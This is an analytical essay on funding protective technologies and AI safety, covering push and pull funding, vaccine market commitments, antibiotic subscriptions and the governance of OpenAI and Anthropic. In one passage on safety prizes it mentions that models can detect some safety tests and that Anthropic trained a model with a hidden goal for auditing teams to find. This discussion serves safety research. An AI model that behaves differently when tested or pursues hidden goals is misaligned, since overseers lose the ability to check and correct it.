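Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concedes that large, lasting speed-ups will be hard to achieve. Commercial investment may be so large that a charity's money makes little difference, or companies may withdraw as they did in the hospital example. But Forethought argues that markets might take a year or two to adjust, which could be long enough. Funders can also choose applications that few customers will pay for, or work that AI will automate slowly, such as experiments that have to wait for cells to grow. A successful demonstration may also attract companies rather than drive them away.

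Vaintrob's interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, raised this objection about cybersecurity. He expected AI companies to spend billions on protecting themselves, which would leave little for a small group of donors to add. Vaintrob answered that governments and biotechnology companies still invest too little. OpenSSL supports her view, because it was short of money even though the security industry was large. Donors should therefore look at who pays for a particular task, whatever the size of the industry. If no customer wants the result, donors should also expect to pay for its upkeep, because no company will take over when the grant ends.

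A better general model may also make a specialised tool obsolete. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this pattern the "bitter lesson" in 2019, after general methods that used more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. If commercial models will do protective work as a by-product, a funder might wait for them.

Vaintrob accepts that many tools will have short lives, but argues that a tool can still help during a dangerous period between two generations of models, and can help people build the tools that replace it. Specialised forecasters have a lead of about six months over general models, and a similar lead would be more than enough in the hospital example. Funders who want longer-lasting results can pay for data and tests, which developers can reuse with the next model, whereas software made for one model may stop being useful when that model does.

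### When attackers can use the same tools

A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers often gain more from AI than defenders do. A virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a cure. Operators of power stations and other critical systems may leave known flaws in place for years because they cannot interrupt service or because the software's maker has closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

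*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) asks whether defenders can start using tools that serve both sides before harmful uses spread. Companies can influence which happens first by controlling access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) sets out three approaches for AI with cybersecurity abilities: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. Anthropic managed access in a similar way with Project Glasswing.

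Early access helps only defenders who can act on it in time. If defenders get a tool in month 20 and attackers get an equivalent in month 24, an operator that needs six months to repair its systems is still exposed for two months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organisations like this, which underestimate their risk and depend on old software. It suggests that governments invest in technology that protects them with little effort from them, or that lets outside suppliers repair their systems faster. This seems a better use of public money than helping large banks, which already have good reason to protect themselves.

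*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses doubt that defences will work against every catastrophic weapon. That is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but defences that stop only some dangers can still be valuable, and the paper acknowledges that defensive technology may avoid some risks. If three independent dangers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 27 percent. Eliminating one of the dangers lowers it to 19 percent.

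### What if the danger speeds up too?

Work on a protective application might also speed up AI in general. In the hospital example, suppose the project brings the remedy forward by four months, but criminals or AI companies learn something from it that brings the threat forward by two, to month 22. The remedy arrives in month 23, still a month late. A funder has to consider how much more the project speeds up the remedy than the danger.

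Forethought thinks this effect will be very small for applications such as negotiation tools, which contribute little to AI research. They might attract investment to AI, but they might also draw talented people away from building more powerful models. An AI that automates safety research could have a much larger effect, because the same methods may help automate other AI research. Forethought recommends weighing the benefit of having such a tool early against the benefit of more time to prepare. That is sensible, but both benefits are hard to estimate, and a company that profits from faster AI is badly placed to judge them.

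Bostrom's case for early superintelligence is an extreme example. He expected superintelligence to shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology but no adequate defence. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make the situation worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

### Can anyone tell what will protect?

Technologies that seem purely defensive can still be dangerous. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a system to stop Soviet missiles. Nielsen notes that many analysts feared it would make the United States more willing to attack first, since the country would have less to fear from retaliation. People also disagree about whether cooling the planet by altering the atmosphere would protect or endanger it. A country could even use a vaccine to protect its own people before launching a biological attack.

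Experts have also missed dangers. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied how surfaces reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that unreliable predictions can still be useful. A technology's effects are easier to predict when the danger follows directly from what it does, when it improves gradually, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to learn from experience. Nielsen agrees that fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk. He worries more about long-range bets, and recommends that independent people with different views regularly reassess them. Unlike brain implants, which Buterin hopes will help people keep up with AI, air filters and DNA screening pass Sandberg's test fairly easily because they act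 directly on a known danger.

### Speeding up or slowing down?

Forethought prefers speeding up remedies to slowing down dangers because the first approach makes fewer enemies and needs less agreement. Sandberg makes a similar point about acting alone. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of building a dangerous technology, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. A protective project has the same chance of finding a backer among ten funders who are each 10 percent likely to support it. So does a harmful project that looks protective, which is another reason to want independent review.

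Restrictions can still help. Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can enforce the ban. Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed restrictions too quickly, and compares them to door locks, which are worth having even though a determined burglar can get past them.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin responded to critics who feared that superintelligence might be only a few years away, too soon for protective technologies to be ready. He proposed making people who use, supply or develop AI legally liable for the damage it does. He also suggested extending liability to the owners of equipment that an AI takes over. Such a rule would have given the owners of the computers hijacked in 2000 a reason to pay for better security.

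If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. In one version, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. In the hospital example, a one-year delay would move the threat to month 36, giving hospitals plenty of time even without a speed-up. But the hospitals' remedy also relies on AI, so cutting computing power could delay it too. The plan would work better for remedies such as air filters and stockpiled masks, which factories could keep producing during the pause.

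Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, identified two gaps in d/acc that the later essay only partly fills. First, d/acc needs a way to make safety more profitable, for which Buterin suggests liability and new methods of funding public goods. Second, it has no good answer to a technology that almost anyone could make and no defence could stop. Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy in that case may be to avoid discovering how to make it.

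### Has anyone changed the order on purpose?

Sandberg's clearest example of a protective technology developed before the danger is encryption that can resist quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption. In response, NIST invited replacements in 2016 and published its first standards for them in 2024, before anyone was known to have built such a machine.

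This success came under unusually favourable conditions. Researchers had decades of warning, and governments, banks and technology companies all had secrets to protect. Once a standard is published, organisations still have to adopt it. A spy can copy encrypted messages today and read them when a quantum computer becomes available, so an organisation that switches too late may already have lost its secrets. Researchers may also find weaknesses in the new systems.

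Solar power shows that a long effort can speed up the development of a substitute. Governments and companies paid for research while solar power was still too expensive to compete, and Sandberg reports that the price of panels has fallen by about 20 percent each time total sales have doubled. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by 89 percent. But coal and oil had already been warming the climate for generations, so solar power limited a danger that had already arrived. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) states that the strategy can still be useful this late.

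The American government began to require locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, also after the danger had arrived. Sandberg adds that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to adopt them, and may have set some codes to all zeros.

None of these histories can show when the remedy would have arrived without deliberate effort. Encryption is the best evidence that people can have a remedy ready before the danger arrives, but the first standards came 30 years after Shor's discovery. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a funder saw a danger only months away and got a remedy into use in time.

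## Which ways of paying for public-benefit technology have worked?

A funder who wants a protective technology early can pay researchers to try, or promise to pay whoever succeeds. Economists call the first approach push funding, which includes grants, and the second pull funding, which includes prizes and guaranteed purchases. A funder who gives a grant chooses the project and loses the money if it fails. Prizes let firms choose their own projects and make them bear their own losses, but the funder has to define success years ahead, precisely enough to prevent disputes about whether it has happened.

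### When a firm accepts the money

Suppose a new treatment costs $100 million to develop, has a 20 percent chance of working, and would earn $200 million from ordinary customers if it did. The expected revenue is only $40 million, so no firm will try. A firm that cares about its average result will accept a grant if:

G + pV ≥ C

It will compete for a prize if:

p(V + P) ≥ C

The grant has to be at least $60 million and the prize at least $300 million. The funder pays the prize only if the project succeeds, which has a one in five chance, so at those minimums either option costs the funder $60 million on average.

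Pull funding works better when firms know more than the funder. Suppose another firm privately knows that its treatment has only a 5 percent chance of success. It would accept an offer to cover its full $100 million cost, but it wouldn't pursue the $300 million prize, because its expected return would be $25 million.

Push funding works better than a prize when the prize money would take years to arrive. If the firm spends $100 million now, waits five years and has investors who want 15 percent a year, the prize has to rise to about $806 million. That prize has an expected cost of $132 million in today's money for a government that borrows at 4 percent, whereas a grant of about $80 million would be enough. If the firm sees only an even chance that a future government will pay, the prize has to double again.

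| Method | Who chooses the project | Who loses if it fails | What the funder specifies in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agency on the DARPA model | A programme manager | The funder | A technical goal, which can change |
| Advance market commitment | Firms | Firms | The product, price and quantity |
| Antibiotic subscription | Firms | Firms, until regulators approve the drug | How to score a drug's value |
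| Focused research organisation | Its founders and the funder | The funder | One tool and an end date |

Landsat's free images come from a simpler arrangement, in which a government pays for something it already knows how to make and gives it away. The methods in the table are for things that don't exist yet or that nobody makes enough of.

### Research agencies on the DARPA model

DARPA, the military agency behind ARPANET and the AI Cyber Challenge, hires programme managers for about three to five years and gives each a budget and unusual freedom. A manager sets a goal, picks teams without needing a review panel's approval, and can stop a disappointing project and move its money elsewhere. In 2013 the agency promised Moderna up to $25 million for work on mRNA medicines against infections, seven years before the company had a product to sell.

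Famous successes are weak evidence, because few people remember the failures. ARPA-E, which Congress created to do for energy what DARPA does for defence, allows a better test. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 startups that won early ARPA-E awards in 2010. According to UMass Amherst, these firms patented at twice the rate of similar ones. Startups funded by other government programmes did not have this advantage.

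The winners did no better commercially than clean-energy startups that had never applied. Physics Today reports that the study compared them with 1,262 other firms on survival, venture capital, acquisitions and share offerings. The winners outperformed rejected applicants, though the agency may have picked stronger firms. With only 25 winners, the study could also have missed a moderate commercial benefit.

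Inventors funded by DARPA can often sell to the armed forces. ARPA-E, which funds energy research, has no comparable buyer, so an inventor with a better battery has to compete with cheap natural gas. Push funding seems to have produced inventions but few customers in this case, so a protective technology that nobody buys would probably need a second source of money after the research ends.

### A promised market for vaccines

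An advance market commitment is a promise to subsidise purchases of a product if a firm makes it. The promise has to come before the firm invests, because a firm that has already paid for its research and factory cannot hold out for a good price, as with the anthrax vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the terms. The expected need was 200 million doses a year. A firm that promised to supply 30 million a year, or 15 percent of that need, secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. In return it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. Over the 300 million doses supplied in that time, the subsidy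 came to 75 cents a dose. GSK and Pfizer accepted these terms in 2010.

Linking the subsidy to capacity was important because, with a plain subsidy on each dose, a sole supplier could build a small factory and still collect the whole fund, only more slowly.

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine with saving about 700,000 lives, at an initial cost of $83 for each healthy year of life. A third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 with a reported price of $2 a dose.

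People disagree about how much of this the promise caused. One pneumococcal vaccine already existed for rich countries, and versions suited to poorer ones were in late trials. The money could therefore speed up factory construction and deliveries, but little remained to be invented. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

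Gavi, the partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries, supported the pneumococcal vaccine with an advance commitment. The best available comparison is the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported that vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine, and 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

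Comparing just two vaccines gives weak evidence, since rotavirus vaccine may have been scarce for unrelated reasons. But the promise could have been worthwhile without causing the whole difference. If it produced only a tenth of those 12 million years, each year would have cost $1,250, based on the full $1.5 billion. That is close to annual income per person in many of the countries, which is roughly the WHO's upper limit for calling a treatment highly cost-effective.

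Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, also objected to the price. It campaigned for $5 per child, when three doses cost $10.50. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is a worse mistake than offering too much, because children die if the firms refuse. They estimate that $3.50 a dose was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk of refusal, though that figure depends on what else the savings would have bought. They also concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both stayed in the program when the price fell to $2.90.

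Advance commitments were originally proposed for inventions that are still far off, but they have a much shorter record there. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, find that the best design changes markedly with a product's stage of development. Politicians favour products that are nearly ready, because they want a success before leaving office and the products' makers lobby them. A commitment to a distant product also risks rewarding one that meets every technical requirement but that nobody wants. To guard against this, the 2020 paper proposes making users pay a small part of the price.

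### Antibiotics by subscription

In a pilot, Britain signed contracts in July 2022 to pay flat yearly subscriptions for two antibiotics, ceftazidime-avibactam and cefiderocol. NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost, calls these the first contracts of their kind in *A new model for evaluating and purchasing antimicrobials in the UK*. The pilot showed that officials can value a drug without counting doses, but it could not show that subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs were already on sale.

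The full scheme has been slow to start. It has £100 million a year for contracts worth £5 million to £20 million each (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*), enough for five drugs at the top rate or 20 at the bottom. NHS England originally planned for contracts to begin on 1 April 2026 and run for at most three years before any extension. In June a minister told Parliament that they would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Parallel Parliament, *Antimicrobials*, 2026). *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026) also gives that year. A firm deciding whether to spend a decade on a new antibiotic will consider both the delay and the three-year term.

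Even £20 million a year for ten years would cover only about a quarter of the cost of developing a drug. Other countries would have to pay too, but each can wait for the others to do so, because resistant bacteria and the drugs that kill them both cross borders. The European Union adopted a pharmaceutical reform in November 2026 that leaves subscriptions voluntary. The German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* includes an appeal for Germany to introduce a subscription.

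The United States could support a drug almost by itself. The PASTEUR Act would pay $75 million to $300 million a year for each new antibiotic or antifungal, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. At $150 million a year for ten years, a drug would earn $1.5 billion, six times as much as the hypothetical reserve antibiotic in the earlier table. The version of the act summarised by Senator Bennet's office (2026) would provide $6 billion, enough for four such drugs.

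Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020, and it has never had a floor vote in either chamber. The House version went to two committees in February 2026 (LegiScan, *PASTEUR Act of 2026*, 2026). Some lawmakers had worried that health officials would have too much freedom in choosing which drugs deserved contracts, so the sponsors added a system that scores each drug on its innovation, its benefit to patients and its benefit to public health. A drug below a minimum score would get nothing, and higher scores would bring larger contracts. But as Congress fixes more of the judgement in advance, companies will increasingly design drugs to suit the score.

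### Teams that build one shared tool

Some useful tools are too large for a university laboratory to build and too hard to sell to sustain a startup. A focused research organisation is a non-profit team that builds one such tool or dataset over about five years, usually with tens of millions of dollars. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques helped develop the idea, and Convergent Research, which Marblestone co-founded in 2021, has started several of these organisations. Staff work full time toward shared milestones, as they would at a startup, so an engineer can spend a year making software reliable without having to publish a paper about it.

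Convergent's projects include developing cheaper ways to map the connections in a brain and improving Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Google DeepMind used Lean to train a system that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. Charitable money is maintaining a tool that companies rely on, the reverse of what happened with SSL, a commercial product that charities later relied on.

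Nobody has compared these organisations with similar projects that got ordinary grants, and most are too young to judge. While they are building a tool, their fixed lifetime discourages them from drifting into whatever work brings the next grant. But a popular tool needs maintenance indefinitely, and a funder who closes the team without arranging for upkeep could leave a widely used tool with too little money to maintain it, as happened with OpenSSL.

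### Why governments underpay for prevention

All of these methods need somebody to spend money before anything goes wrong, and voters may give politicians little reason to do so. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential votes from 1988 to 2004. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control and planning for hurricanes. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

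Doubling disaster relief spending before an election added about half a percentage point to the vote share of the president's party on average, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons. Relief often goes to particular households as a payment, whereas a flood wall protects everyone behind it. The wall may not prevent any damage until the president who paid for it has left office, and even then voters can't see the damage it prevented.

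The $15 estimate comes closer to testing for underfunding than most figures in this field because it measures the effect of additional spending. It counts only damage to property and crops, so including lives saved would raise it. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between counties, such as geography. But a county may tighten its building rules in the same years that it receives more federal money, and the estimate would then overstate the effect of that money.

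Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about disaster prevention. Voters cannot reward spending they haven't heard of, and a flood wall gets less news coverage than a flood. The researchers surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and ran another survey in 2023. According to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), 69 percent preferred prevention and 20 percent preferred relief. Most still supported more prevention when it meant higher taxes, and ballot measures to pay for it passed about as often as other measures.

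Both findings can be true, because survey questions tell people about a candidate's record on prevention, whereas voters in a real election may never learn about it. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who publicised a new flood wall or a stock of masks might therefore gain more votes than expected. Long contracts also help, because they commit the money while people still remember the last disaster.

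### What public and charitable funders spend on AI safety

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. OpenAI later promised £5.6 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, with 60 projects chosen in eight countries.

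ARIA, a British agency modelled on DARPA, started in 2023 with £800 million for all fields of science. It set aside £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aimed to develop mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. In February 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its support ranged from credits for using AI models to money for starting new organisations.

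These are all push programmes, which is sensible for now because nobody can yet define a solution to AI safety well enough to write it into a contract. They can fund many small studies but not much computing. The Alignment Project's £27 million and Coefficient's $40 million together equal about 17 hours of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' contributions help close that gap, but a researcher who depends on OpenAI's money may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses OpenAI. A government institute runs the fund, which gives researchers some protection.

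### Could foundations buy AI labour?

Foundations mostly pay people, but Cotra, who led Coefficient's grants for technical AI safety in 2024, thinks they may also need to buy large amounts of AI labour for protective research. She told 80,000 Hours that by the early 2030s, AI will probably be better than any human expert at every job that can be done remotely on a computer. A foundation could then put thousands of AI systems to work on vaccines or safety methods within days, without recruiting anyone.

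Suppose a foundation has $1 billion. Human researchers cost $250,000 a year each, so it can buy 4,000 years of their work. If AI can do a year's research for $10,000, the same money buys 100,000 years. If a rush for computing power then raises that price tenfold, the money buys only 10,000 years, which is still more than human researchers could provide but 90 percent less than the foundation expected.

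Cotra suggests hedging by owning chips or shares that gain value when computing gets more expensive, which would recover part of the loss. If the foundation had put half its money into shares that quadrupled in value, it would have $2.5 billion and could buy 25,000 years of research. But the shares could also fall, and a foundation that holds them profits when AI companies race harder, which is awkward for a funder of safety research. Chips keep their computing power whatever happens to prices, but newer ones soon do the same work for less money.

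Money and chips are not enough if the best model isn't for sale. A company whose newest model speeds up its own research may keep it for internal use, or release it only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A foundation with its own chips could run an open model, but it would fall behind attackers or AI developers with a stronger one. It could instead negotiate now for the right to rent a fixed share of a company's computing power, including for work with unreleased models. The company could run this work on its own premises to prevent theft of the model. The contract should probably include penalties, since OpenAI abandoned its 20 percent computing pledge.

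Buying AI labour is an extreme form of push funding, because the foundation pays for every hour whether or not the work is any good. Someone also has to choose the questions and check the answers. A foundation that waits until the 2030s to practise this may be able to afford far more research than it can use, so it would do well to start with small purchases in areas where the answers are easy to check.

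### Matching the method to the work

Biodefence is the field best suited to pull funding, because many of its products are easy to describe. A government can promise to buy 100 million doses of a vaccine that meets a stated standard, or pay a factory a yearly fee to keep spare mask machines ready. Like an antibiotic subscription, the fee buys availability of something the government hopes not to need. The failure of Project BioShield's first contract suggests that governments should define the product clearly and, when buying from a small company, add a grant for early trials to the guaranteed purchase. Sewage monitoring is harder to pay for by results because, as with BioWatch, finding no threat is little evidence that the system works.

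Tools for public reasoning vary more. A funder can score forecasts against events and pay the best forecasters, provided that the questions cover what the public needs to know and not just what is easy to score. There is no similar measure of good mediation. Participants may be pleased with a statement that leaves out the hardest disagreement, so a prize based on their satisfaction could reward flattery. Grants for trials make more sense for mediation tools, with payments from councils or ministries that choose to keep using them. Those payments would serve the same purpose as the small contributions from countries that bought the pneumococcal vaccine. Shared datasets and tests for flattery are good projects for a focused research organisation, as long as somebody agrees to keep them up to date.

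Safety research is the hardest to specify. A prize for a model that passes a safety test would reward developers for training models to pass, and models can already detect some tests. A narrower prize could reward teams for finding a planted fault. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to identify it; three succeeded. A funder could regularly plant faults in models, as DARPA planted flaws in software, and pay the teams that find them quickly. But a team could become very good at finding planted faults and still miss one that arose by accident in training. Most of the money for safety research should therefore go through knowledgeable programme managers who can redirect it when a method turns out to work only in contests.

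## Do organisations founded for a public purpose keep to it?

A grant or a prize pays for a temporary project, but some protective work, such as maintaining shared code or watching for outbreaks, never ends. The organisation that does it has to keep its purpose long after the founders leave, even when something else pays better. Researchers call a gradual move away from that purpose "mission drift". It can happen without bad faith, as when OpenSSL's developers took consulting contracts to support the project and the contracts used up time they needed for the shared code.

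### Who can hold an organisation to its mission?

Founders can write a mission into an organisation's legal structure, which gives somebody the power to enforce it. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power had no such backing. The table shows how five common arrangements work under American law.

| Arrangement | What binds the organisation | Who can enforce it | When money runs short |
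|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit ownership | Nobody may take the profits, and directors must serve the mission | State attorneys general | It can't sell shares in itself, so it finds donors, charges fees or shrinks |
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake | It can sell shares, but the new owners may care only about profit |
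| Trust that appoints directors | Trustees choose some or all of the board | The trustees, and anyone the trust agreement names | Trustees have no money to offer, so investors gain influence |
| Capped returns | Investors can earn only a fixed multiple of what they put in | Whoever would receive the excess | Investors may refuse to pay unless the cap rises |
| Restricted donation | The charity must spend the gift on the donor's chosen purpose | Attorneys general, and sometimes the donor | The gift stays reserved even if the charity can't pay its rent |

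A public benefit corporation gives outsiders the least protection. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. People harmed by the company's products cannot use this rule unless they own enough shares. Shareholders can also vote to give up the public benefit status.

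### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI has tried three of these arrangements, the first of which was a charity. Its founders set it up in 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the founders had believed a charity would be the most effective way to pursue that mission. They announced $1 billion in pledges, but the charity received only about $130 million in donations.

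In 2019 OpenAI, a charity, moved its research into a company that it controlled. The company's first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and the charity would get anything beyond that. The charity's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, mainly because the company had taken over the work.

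In November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The dispute wasn't clearly about profit. But the board had full legal power over the company and still had to reverse its decision, because the employees could take their skills elsewhere.

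In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of its business. An independent company would develop AI, and the charity would fund work in health, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had expected, and that investors wanted ordinary shares. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could cut a $40 billion funding round in half if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the charity in control, and it completed a revised plan in October 2025.

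The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that their purposes support each other, because the foundation's shares are worth more when the company succeeds. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that ordinary shares help the company raise money and keep talented staff.

OpenAI did need capital, because no charity has raised close to what leading AI companies now spend on chips. But its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, and AGI built by another organisation could also do that. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-minded project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI could therefore raise less capital than its competitors and still see its mission achieved.

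### Did the charity get a fair price?

The foundation received 26 percent of OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time, in place of a stake that was reportedly about 2 percent plus all profits above the caps. Which stake is better depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the caps began to bind at $1 trillion, for example, the reported terms would have given the foundation 2 percent of everything below that and all of the rest.

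| Eventual value of OpenAI | Charity's share under the old rules | Foundation's 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | About $320 billion | About $340 billion |
| $5 trillion | About $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new terms are much better for the charity if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse if AGI makes it enormously valuable, which is the outcome the caps were meant for. The foundation also holds a warrant that would recover part of the difference by giving it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot calculate how the old and new terms compare. The coalition also worries that the warrant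 rewards the foundation for speed when the public might need caution.

### What the attorneys general secured

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity exists to serve, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she agreed not to object to the recapitalization after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.

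Not For Private Gain considers this a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but weaker than the 2019 structure. Outside safety and security, directors can put profit first, for instance when deciding what laws to lobby for. The charity also lost its right to govern any future AGI. The company has adopted the charter's promise to help a safer rival, but not in its certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

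When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. OpenAI had a year to raise the number of directors who serve only the foundation from one to two. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, but it failed, which supports his point.

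Outsiders have had little success in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its charitable promise. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the promise (Fortune (2026)). During the trial, a coalition of more than 50 groups asked California's attorney general to reopen his agreement with OpenAI in light of new evidence, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The attorney general's office is the public's main protection because it can act without having been a donor.

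### What the foundation has paid out

By the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares and warrant were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, also reports that the foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Nearly all of this went to 208 community organisations, according to the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

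The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion promise for health and AI resilience has no deadline. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, including money for jobs and community programmes, which the promise does not cover (Taylor (2026), *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. Even if all the approved grants counted toward the $25 billion, they would make up 4 percent of it.

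Private foundations in the United States generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investments each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, that would be more than $8 billion, but the rule does not apply because it is legally a public charity. A slow start is also understandable, because the foundation began 2025 with $14 million on hand and had to hire people who could judge grants. Giving away billions quickly would probably waste some of the money.

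Selling shares to pay for grants could also weaken the foundation's control of the company. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in a year with a two-thirds vote. While the foundation owns 26 percent of the company, they need the votes of about 90 percent of the remaining shares. If its stake fell to 10 percent, they would need about 74 percent.

The money also creates a conflict of interest. The foundation plans to fund independent tests of AI models, which could find faults in OpenAI's products and lower the value of the foundation's shares in the company. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads this programme, co-founded OpenAI. The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, to its board (OpenAI Foundation), and he may be more willing to fund unwelcome research.

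### Anthropic's trust

Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company described publicly in 2023. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect directors. The number it can elect was designed to grow in stages to a majority of the board. Trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect their own successors.

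This avoids a problem with OpenAI's structure, because the trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's value rises. But the public has less protection if the trustees do their job badly. The company and some large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, and no attorney general has negotiated conditions like those OpenAI accepted. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

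Investors would probably hesitate to use that power while Anthropic is doing well, because a public fight could drive away staff and customers. The trustees would face a harder test if they wanted to delay a profitable model while rivals released theirs. They can replace directors, but they can't supply the billions of dollars the company might lose by waiting. Anthropic has indicated it won't slow down alone.

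### A lifeboat charity and a lost satellite

The Royal National Lifeboat Institution has rescued people around the British and Irish coasts since 1824 without charging them. Most of its crew are volunteers, and more than half of its income comes from gifts in wills. When its finances weakened in 2019, it announced it would cut about 135 jobs but kept its lifeboats running.

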